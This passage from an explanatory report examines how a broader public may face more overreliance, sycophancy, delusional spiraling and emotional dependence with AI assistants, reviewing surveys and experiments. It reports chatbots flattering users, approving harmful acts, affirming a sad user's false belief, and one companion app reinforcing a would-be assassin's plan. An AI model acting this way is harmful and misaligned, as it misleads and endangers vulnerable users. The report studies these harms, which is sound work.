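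The effect of a new model is the easiest to isolate, because the company controls which model people get. It could assign two models at random to similar users in the same week and compare the rates. An easier method is to have a new model continue old conversations. Anthropic did this in its 2026 study of personal guidance, using real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Since the requests were the same, a change in users can't explain the difference. But replaying conversations doesn't show how people would have responded to the new answers, or whether different people would have used the assistant. To explain the rise in 2025, Anthropic would have to run conversations from late 2024 through both Claude Sonnet 4 and the model it replaced.

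Privacy makes it harder to follow users over time, but Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and rates for each group, not records of individuals. A company could classify each month's conversations, delete them on the usual schedule, and keep a table of shares and rates by topic, model and sign-up date.

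## Overreliance: who acts on wrong answers

A wrong answer from an assistant harms someone only after four steps: the assistant makes a mistake, the user doesn't notice it, no check catches it, and the user acts on the answer. People differ at each step, so a broader public may be more at risk at one step and less at another.

### From a wrong answer to a mistaken action

Let $e$ be the chance that an answer is wrong and $n$ the chance that the user notices. Let $c$ be the chance that a user who hasn't noticed checks the answer and finds the mistake, and $a$ the chance that a user who still doesn't know about it acts on the answer. The chance that a question ends in a mistaken action is then

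$$e \times (1-n) \times (1-c) \times a$$

Not every such action counts as overreliance, since an answer for a pub quiz is hardly worth checking.

The chances of getting a wrong answer, missing the mistake and acting on it multiply, so modest differences between users can produce a large difference in the result. In an invented example, three people ask 1,000 questions each. The early user knows the subjects well, notices half of the mistakes, catches half of the rest by checking, and acts on 80% of the answers that remain. The newcomer asks less clearly, gets more wrong answers, notices 20% of the mistakes, and catches 25% of the rest by checking. The wary newcomer does the same but acts on only 30% of the remaining answers.

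| | Early user | Newcomer | Wary newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Not noticed | 50 | 96 | 96 |
| Not caught by checking | 25 | 72 | 72 |
| Acted on | 20 | 58 | 22 |

The newcomer acts on nearly three times as many wrong answers as the early user. The wary newcomer acts on about as many as the early user, despite being no better at spotting mistakes. But caution also leads the wary newcomer to act on only 264 of the 880 right answers, compared with 704 for the other newcomer.

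At the first step, error rates depend on the model and also on what people ask and how they ask it. Newcomers may leave out details that the assistant needs, a problem examined in an Oxford study of the public using chatbots for medical decisions. Some subjects are also harder for the model. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), a study of technology support for older adults, experts judged 69% of GPT-4o's solutions to be accurate. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and newer models probably do better. People aged 60 and over reported high confidence that they could follow the solutions, but the study didn't test whether they could tell a wrong solution from a right one.

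Whether users notice a mistake depends mostly on how well they know the subject. A tax accountant will probably spot an invented tax rule but may know nothing about rashes. Existing users therefore lose some of their protection against wrong answers when they move from work questions to personal ones.

Consulting an assistant can also make people surer of a wrong answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles that tempt the solver towards a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, whose accuracy the researchers varied. Those who received faulty advice were less accurate than those who had no assistant, and consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it misled them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports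 that people are less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Someone who would otherwise have admitted ignorance, and perhaps asked a pharmacist, may rely on the assistant's wrong answer instead.

Checking an AI assistant's answer takes time and another source. Many of the well-paid, highly educated early users probably had a friend who was a doctor or lawyer. A broader public includes more people who would have to wait a long time or pay a fee to consult one. Research on checking can miss part of this public. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults, aged 18 to 86, about how they verify chatbots' answers, but excluded anyone who used AI less than once a month.

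Whether people act on a wrong answer depends on how sure they are of their own judgment. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment on AI advice, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to change a decision for every 20 points less confidence they had in it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Low confidence is sensible in someone who knows little about a subject, but it means the people worst at spotting bad advice are the most likely to take it.

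### Whether later users are less skeptical

Surveys mostly find that older people are no less skeptical of AI than younger people. About four in ten of the over-50s in AARP's study distrusted AI's accuracy. *Older Adults' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence as a Source of Advice* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,008 Americans aged 18 to 96, and a later paper on misleading AI explanations cites it as evidence that older adults are more skeptical of AI advice. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people read made-up predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from AI, and the older participants believed them less. But the participants' average age was 41, so the result is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

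Many older people have no settled view of AI. Pew found that 21% of Americans aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. When asked how it would affect them personally, 29% of the older group were unsure, compared with 12% of the younger group. Someone without an opinion of AI could either dismiss its answers or accept them.

Age may also make people more trusting. Natalie Ebner, who studies elder fraud at the University of Florida, told Think Global Health that older adults have more "truth bias", a tendency to assume that what they hear is true. She was discussing deliberate scams, and an assistant's unintended errors may not have the same effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that age and education matter, but that their effects vary with social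 context and the kind of AI. A single claim about older people is therefore unlikely to hold for both chatbots and self-driving cars.

Older people who use chatbots ask them about serious matters despite being wary of them. Pew found that 11% of people 65 and over have used chatbots for medical advice, compared with 27% of those under 30, but most of this gap exists because fewer older people use chatbots at all. Among users, the figures imply that 48% of the older group and 41% of the younger group have asked for medical advice, a difference too small to mean much.

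### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

Later users may also be less skeptical because they probably know less about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are often more willing to use it. In four preliminary polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite.

Tully and colleagues ran seven studies. The first compared countries using an index of AI talent, and the others gave people 17- or 25-question multiple-choice tests about AI. For studies 2 to 7, the last column of the table is calculated from the published results and shows how receptivity differs for someone one standard deviation more knowledgeable about AI.

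| Study | Participants | Receptivity to AI | Difference with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with positive statements about AI products | About 6 percentage points lower when the talent score doubles |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.18 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.22 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.46 |
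| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.09 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.35 or +0.24, depending on the tasks |

The differences are fairly consistent in direction, but most are small. Study 1 is the weakest evidence because its index counts things like AI job titles and programming activity, which reflect a country's specialists more than its public. Its attitude data also come from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

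Tully and colleagues propose that people who don't know how AI works are keener on it because it seems more magical to them. Someone who thinks that writing a funny story takes a sense of humour will be amazed that a machine can do it. People who scored lower on the tests did rate AI as more magical, and in study 5 they reported more awe. Study 7 tested the idea by varying the tasks. People with less knowledge were keener on AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, but people with more knowledge were keener on it for tasks like checking a news outlet's facts and sources. The link between low knowledge and enthusiasm may therefore be weak or absent for factual questions, where much overreliance can occur.

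In study 5, less-informed people were more willing to adopt AI than better-informed people, even though they thought it was less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. It would therefore also be inaccurate to call them less skeptical. They weren't especially old either, since test scores in study 3 had no significant relationship with age.

None of the seven studies gave people a wrong answer to see whether they would act on it. Study 2 came closest. It used a scale that started at not using the chatbot and ended at submitting its text unchanged. In between were using it for ideas or a first draft, and then fact-checking its text. Students who knew less about AI gave answers closer to submitting the text unchanged, but the assignments were hypothetical. About 42% of the students failed a check that they were reading the questions, although excluding them didn't change the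 significance of the result.

A reanalysis of study 3 further weakens the case as it applies to chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, points out that the study averaged use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT with use of image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. When Inouzhe Valdes separated them, knowledge of AI didn't significantly predict use of writing assistants, but each extra standard deviation of knowledge was associated with about one-third lower odds of having tried the other tools.

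The result for writing assistants depends on which other traits the analysis holds constant. With the original study's controls, which include enthusiasm for new technology, people who knew less about AI used writing assistants significantly more. But people who know more about AI tend to be more enthusiastic about technology, and enthusiasm leads to use. Controlling for enthusiasm removes this effect by comparing equally enthusiastic people, so the analysis without that control better reflects who actually uses writing assistants.

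Results also vary with the kind of knowledge researchers measure. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more tolerant of AI use in writing. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better found uses of AI less acceptable. Teaching the public about AI could therefore raise or lower its use, and a change in use would not show whether people had become better at spotting mistakes.

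### Experiments by age and education

Experiments can test more directly whether people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people exam-style questions with an AI system's answer and an explanation. Some answers were right, and others were wrong but persuasively explained. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. The better they can tell the difference, the more their trust should drop from right answers to wrong ones.

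Older participants did better on this measure. Trust fell by 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24, by about 0.6 among those aged 45 to 64, and by 1.07 among those 65 and over. Older participants also relied more on what they already knew and less on the explanation. Trust also fell more among participants with more education. It fell by 0.19 among people with less formal education or some college, by 0.56 among those with bachelor's degrees, and by 0.59 among those with master's degrees.

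These differences are uncertain. The group over 65 was small, and the analysis treated each rating as independent even though each person gave up to 40, which makes chance differences between a few people look more reliable than they are. Fan and colleagues recruited participants from a US university and from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where participants needed to have completed at least 500 jobs. A 70-year-old with that record is probably more comfortable online than most people that age. Many of the youngest participants may have been students partway through a degree, and if so, the results for age and education partly describe the same people. The experiment also measured whether people trusted an answer rather than whether they acted on it, which they can do even if they distrust it.

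A Japanese experiment suggests the opposite. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves five. In one, the participant would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and in the other, push a man off a footbridge. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT arguing against their judgment, and judged again.

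| Changed sides after ChatGPT's argument | Students | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The overall difference between the age groups in how often people changed sides was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The older group's ratings did shift significantly further in the switch dilemma, even though its members had been more confident in their first judgments. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who changed sides had scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't.

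The dilemmas have no right answer, so changing sides wasn't a mistake, and some participants may have heard a good argument. The experiment also included no comparison with the same argument from a person. But the older participants resemble likely future users more closely than an online workforce does, because only 9 of the 74 had ever used a chatbot, compared with 47 of the 56 students. That difference also means the experiment can't fully separate the effect of age from that of unfamiliarity with chatbots. The older group's average IQ was well above the norm for its age, so a more typical group might have changed sides more often.

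The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Fan and colleagues tested whether people notice errors in questions with known answers, where a lifetime of general knowledge helps. That knowledge helps less in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, which tested whether people hold to a judgment under pressure from a fluent argument. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* found that reliance on AI advice fell by 0.36 percentage points for each year of age, or about 14 points over 40 years. Lower overall reliance could mean that people make fewer mistakes or that they ignore good advice, as the wary newcomer does.

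No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given older and younger people wrong chatbot answers on an everyday topic, such as a medicine or a pension, and compared how many checked the answers and how many acted on them. Such an experiment would settle the matter. Tamura and colleagues describe research on older adults and language models as extremely limited. Evidence on people with little schooling is at least as scarce. All of the older participants in Japan had finished secondary education, and the lowest education group in the American experiment included people who had been to college.

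### Why distrust doesn't prevent reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. In the Japanese experiment, general trust in AI didn't differ between the age groups and didn't predict who changed sides. In both dilemmas, people who found the decision difficult were more likely to change sides. In one dilemma, so were people who had little confidence in their first judgment.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) studied why people use a source they distrust. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. Some explanations were wrong, and some were labeled with the wrong author.

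The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected AI to invent facts and get maths wrong, but used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another called AI terrible at maths but said it was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning.

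If this pattern is general, warning people that the assistant makes mistakes may reduce their trust without reducing their reliance, because they rely on it for reasons other than trust. Those reasons could be stronger among the broader public. A person who is embarrassed about a symptom or can't afford a lawyer has more reason to ask a chatbot than a student who can ask a teaching assistant. With only eight computer science students, the study can't show how common this is, and it relied on their own descriptions of their habits. The students also knew enough to expect errors, and at least one mentioned checking the answers in private, so they were better placed than people who rely on AI for the same reasons but can't check it.

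### New and experienced users

Practice with an assistant might teach people where it goes wrong. In a sample from February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, partly because they brought different tasks. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 with further controls for the model, country, language and type of use.

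The most obvious explanation is that users learn with practice. Longer-standing users more often worked through several versions with Claude and less often handed over a whole task, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake. If practice explains the gap between them and newcomers, today's newcomers will catch up, and the risk is highest in a user's first months and whenever many people join at once.

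But people who signed up earlier may have been different from the start. They may have written clearer requests on their first day than a typical newcomer will after a year. The controls adjust for the task, but they can't adjust for these differences between people. If these differences explain the gap, newcomers won't close it, and the average success rate will fall as they make up more of the users.

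Survivorship could also produce the gap, because people who got poor results may have left before anyone counted them. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. Within six months, 5 people from the first group and 25 from the second stop using the assistant. The remaining 70 succeed in about 73% of their conversations, so a gap of about 3 points appears although nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges both alternatives and expects to separate them from learning as it gathers more data. That will require following the same accounts from sign-up, including those that become inactive.

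The measure of success also makes overreliance harder to study. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded from its transcript. If a user notices a mistake and objects, the transcript contains evidence of the failure. But the conversation may well count as a success when a user accepts a wrong answer about their two tablets, says thank you and takes both.

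## Sycophancy: who is affected by flattery and agreement

A programmer can check an assistant's praise by running the code, but someone who asks whether they were right to leave their sister off a guest list can't check the answer that way. The sister could tell them otherwise, but a person who feels sure they were right has less reason to call her. Someone who suspects a neighbour of spying is even worse off, because almost anything the neighbour does next, such as closing the curtains, can look like confirmation.

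On such matters, correction mostly comes from other people. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that friends, relatives and clinicians may offer another view or express doubt, whereas a chatbot tends to adapt to the user's tone and account of events. An agreeable answer that is harmless to someone who also talks to a friend can therefore harm someone who talks to nobody else.

### Three ways groups can differ

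The effect of sycophancy on a group depends on how often its members invite agreement, how often the assistant agrees when it shouldn't, and how much each such answer influences them. Suppose a programmer asks for an opinion on a personal matter 5 times a year, and the assistant wrongly agrees 20% of the time. Someone going through a divorce asks 100 times a year, and the assistant wrongly agrees 30% of the time. The programmer gets 1 misleading answer a year and the other person gets 30, so their risks differ greatly even if each answer influences them equally.

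Experiments usually assign people at random to an agreeable assistant or a critical one. This fixes how often participants ask and what they hear, so the experiment can compare only how much the answers influence them. It could show no difference between two groups even if one of them hears thirty times as many misleading judgments in ordinary use.

### How often assistants agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models available in 2025 with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models approved of what the user had done or planned in about 87% of the answers that took a clear side, compared with 39% for human advisers. Most answers from both models and humans took no clear side, so the 87% is not a share of all answers. The appendix to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,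 2025) gives results for each model.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. A third set contained statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models approved of these 47% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 22% for a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to 71% for one from DeepSeek, so a user's exposure to sycophancy depends heavily on which assistant they use. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

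The same model can also respond differently to users depending on their mood. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers and compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

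Some test messages contained only the question. Others added a sentence about the user's feelings, their attitude to the assistant or the stakes, and some also stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and tells them they're right.

| Content of the message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
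|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and deference to the assistant | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. A sad person may therefore get a worse answer than a cheerful person who asks the same thing. A company could easily miss this in its averages. If the share of messages from sad users rose from 2% to 10%, and all other messages contained only the question, the average gap would rise from 7.5 to 7.9 points.

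Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any further training would have had the same effect. They trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing the models to be warm, without further training, also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to commercial assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues used simpler training than large companies do, and they acknowledge that messages that combine personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare. But more elaborate training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

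### Experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested how much agreement influences people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't.

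In the third experiment, 800 people each described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, the other as unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the estimated differences between the agreeing and disapproving versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, reply in varied styles (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply from "AI" or "human" (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
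|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends were smaller when they discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Even so, a single conversation changed how right they felt by about a point. Agreement also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when asked to write to the other person in the dispute; 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had met with disapproval.

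These figures don't measure the effect of consulting an assistant, because the experiments had no group without one. Some of the difference may come from the disapproving assistant, which was told to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The live chats dealt with deliberately ambiguous quarrels, so some participants may have been right to think they weren't at fault. A person who isn't at fault doesn't clearly benefit if a harsh assistant leads them to apologise. All the outcomes except the written messages are ratings people gave straight after the exchange, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later made peace.

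In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label didn't significantly change how much the reply influenced them. Being skeptical of AI therefore did little to protect people from being swayed by its agreement, much as distrust didn't stop the students in the previous section from relying on AI.

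### Who moved further

To see whether some people are more susceptible, the researchers tested for interactions, meaning whether the effect of sycophancy grows or shrinks with a trait such as age. This is separate from the effect of the trait itself. Older participants who imagined a quarrel felt slightly less in the right than younger ones did, whichever reply they read, but agreement didn't sway them significantly more or less than it swayed younger participants.

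Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of agreeable replies varied with people's age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and use of AI. The preprint reports these tests for the live chats and the first imagined-quarrel experiment, and its figures imply about 258 tests across six outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 13 apparent effects in that many tests, and the researchers found 12. The one effect that remained after they corrected for the number of tests was that an agreeable reply did more to convince people they were in the right if they had more positive attitudes to AI. This effect didn't clearly recur in the live chats. The later version in *Science* adds that agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, but that is a judgment about the adviser, not a trait such as age.

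The two apparent effects of age both suggested that older people were less taken with the agreeable assistant, but neither remained statistically significant after the correction. This doesn't show that age makes no difference. Each extra year of age appeared to reduce the effect of sycophancy on the intention to return by 0.023 points, with a margin of error of 0.022. The difference between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.8 points, more than twice the average effect.

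The sample also limits what the experiments can show about later users. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and their average age was 38 in the first experiment and 36 in the live chats. Sycophancy influenced a broad group of ordinary adults, so its effects probably aren't limited to a small, fragile minority. The researchers didn't test whether dementia, severe loneliness or psychosis changed the effects, so they could be larger among people with any of these.

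Age may matter more through how often people ask for advice than through how easily they are swayed. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of American singles in which nearly half of those under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. If agreement influences everyone about equally, the people who ask most often are most at risk, and for relationship advice those are probably young people. A shift towards older users could then reduce this harm per user, unless older people start asking for such advice as often.

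### Decisions where advice can help

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reported a more reassuring result. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a fund, how much tax someone owes, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most decisions affected what participants earned. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone, some after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, and some after chatting with an assistant told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

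Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet these chats moved people away from their leanings on average. When people decided alone, those who leaned towards a high answer and those who leaned towards a low one were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann call this depolarization. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

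With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was almost the same as when people decided alone. Sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their existing leanings, but something else outweighed this effect when people used the ordinary assistant. That was probably useful information, because the ordinary assistant also made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
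|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quarrels, including participants' own | Money, forecasts, policy and games |
| Agreeable assistant compared with | A disapproving assistant | No assistant |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right, and intentions | Decisions, mostly with money at stake |
| What the assistant can add | Another view of the user's own account | Facts, calculations and overlooked considerations |

The two results are compatible. An assistant that flatters someone about their tax calculation can still point out a tax band they forgot. In a quarrel, the assistant has only the user's account, and the most useful thing it could add is the other person's point of view. The agreeable assistant in the live chats mentioned that point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

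Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, which is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy is especially dangerous on moral questions. But keeping most of $3 doesn't threaten a person's self-image the way wronging a sister does. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved.

People who used AI at least weekly showed more depolarization than those who used it less (p = 0.02). They may have learned to discount flattery or be better at getting useful information from a chat. If either skill comes with practice, newcomers benefit less from an assistant's advice at first. But this was one of at least five comparisons between kinds of user, and the difference would probably not be statistically significant after a correction like the one Cheng and colleagues used. People who named flattery as a drawback of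 AI were no more depolarized than anyone else, so awareness of the problem doesn't seem to be enough. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 59% holding a degree, compared with 34% of American adults.

### People prone to delusional beliefs

Cheng and colleagues' averages could hide a severe effect on a few people. Suppose 1 person in 200 is prone to delusions (four people in the live-chat experiment), and agreement moves them 3 points further than it moves anyone else. The average effect would rise by only 0.015 points, far less than its margin of error of about 0.22. The researchers also chose low-stakes quarrels to avoid causing distress, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when someone asks an assistant about a conspiracy against them.

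Much of the evidence on such people comes from case reports. The press uses "AI psychosis" for cases in which people develop delusions during long or intense use of a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis, that nobody has established that chatbots cause the condition, and that its scale is unclear.

In one well-documented case, police in 2021 arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For about a month he had been talking to a "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app. Clinicians judged him to be psychotic. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that the chatbot affirmed his beliefs without resistance, built on them and helped him refine his plan. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) collects users' own accounts, including one about a friend with earlier mental health problems who became fully delusional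 after several months of using ChatGPT.

The Human Line Project has the largest collection, with almost 300 documented cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Such collections show that the problem exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, or how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

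The two measured rates have a different weakness, which is that neither shows how many people the assistant made worse. The 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs can't be converted into a number of people. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 people when it published the figure. But some people have psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, so this count would rise as more of the public joined even if ChatGPT harmed nobody.

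Chandra and colleagues built a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot can make even a perfectly logical user very confident in a false belief. In a simpler, invented example, a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbour is spying on him. He assumes that the assistant is impartial, and that it would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong, so each agreement should multiply the odds by four. After one agreement he puts the chance at 50%, after two at 80% and after three at 94%. But if the assistant would have agreed whatever the truth, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be at 20%.

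His mistake is to treat the assistant as an independent source. This fits the finding that agreement has more effect on people who see their adviser as objective, and it suggests that people without a disorder can be misled too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar idea by having people work out a hidden rule while talking to an AI agent. In the classic version of this task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guess that the rule is "even numbers going up", when the actual rule is any rising numbers. Someone who tests only numbers that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, is told "yes" and becomes surer of the wrong rule. Batista and Griffiths found that confirming answers from an AI could similarly leave people certain of beliefs that were far from the truth.

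*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. Users had a strong but brief influence on what the chatbot said, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. This pattern is consistent with a loop in which each side reinforces the other. But these were extraordinarily heavy users, whose logs average more than 20,000 messages each. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented the delusions.

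A survey of 1,055 people in many countries gives some evidence about who invites agreement from AI. For *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gave them a standard questionnaire that measures proneness to delusional thinking in the general population. People with higher scores more often turned to AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed. The correlation was moderate (0.37), so the scores account for about 14% of the variation in this behaviour.

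People who are prone to delusions may be exposed to more sycophancy because they ask for agreement more often, even if each agreeable answer influences them no more than it does anyone else. However, they also more often reported feeling patronised by the AI and suspicious of its constant support. People with higher scores for delusional thinking were also more likely to hide how much they used AI from their families and therapists (a correlation of 0.42), who are best placed to question a false belief. CIP's survey measured everything at one time and relied on people's own reports, so it can't show whether delusional thinking leads people to seek validation from AI or the validation encourages the thinking.

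## Emotional dependence: who becomes attached

Emotional dependence on an AI assistant can begin with a practical request. For example, someone asks for help wording an apology to their partner and mentions feeling ashamed. The assistant writes the apology and adds a few kind words about the shame. The next time the person feels ashamed, they may open the assistant just for comfort.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare this route to a friendship between colleagues, who begin by working together and later share something personal. Emotional support comes up during an ordinary task and turns out better than the person expected, so they go back. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices. The assistant is also available late at night, and people worry less about burdening it or being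 judged than they would with a colleague.

If dependence usually develops this way, anyone who uses an assistant for ordinary tasks is at risk, not only people who download a companionship app. But that depends on how many of them go from the first kind word to the later steps.

### Evidence for the route from tasks to support

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* is a perspective piece that draws on other studies. It cites a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that about 3% of conversations on general-purpose assistants involve it. For the first step of the route, it relies on an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom weren't looking for one when they started. Because the analysis covers people who were already attached, it can't be used to estimate how often practical use leads to attachment.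 Even if 900 of 1,000 members started with a practical task, millions of other people may have done the same tasks without forming any bond.

Users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, show a similar drift. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 47% of those who gave a different main reason described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of them may have been describing a role in a story.

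*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the perspective piece, tested the later steps in two experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then ignored the choice and randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, participants said whom they would choose next time. The "before" column comes from the published group sizes.

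| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI before | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Most of the difference between 70% and 46% came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. These people had expected the stranger to judge them, but afterwards they rated strangers as much less judgmental than before. Among people who talked to AI, the share choosing AI hardly changed. Shi and colleagues emphasise the difference as evidence that talking to AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but the experiments show at least as clearly that a short human conversation can draw people away from AI.

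There is better evidence that a good experience changes expectations. After talking to the AI, people who had wanted a human rated its emotional support as highly as people who had chosen AI had expected it to be. They still enjoyed the conversation less than those who had chosen AI, even though a language model rated the AI as equally empathetic in both groups' transcripts. Reluctant new users may therefore get less from an assistant than enthusiasts do, but still think better of it than they did before.

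### The four-week trial

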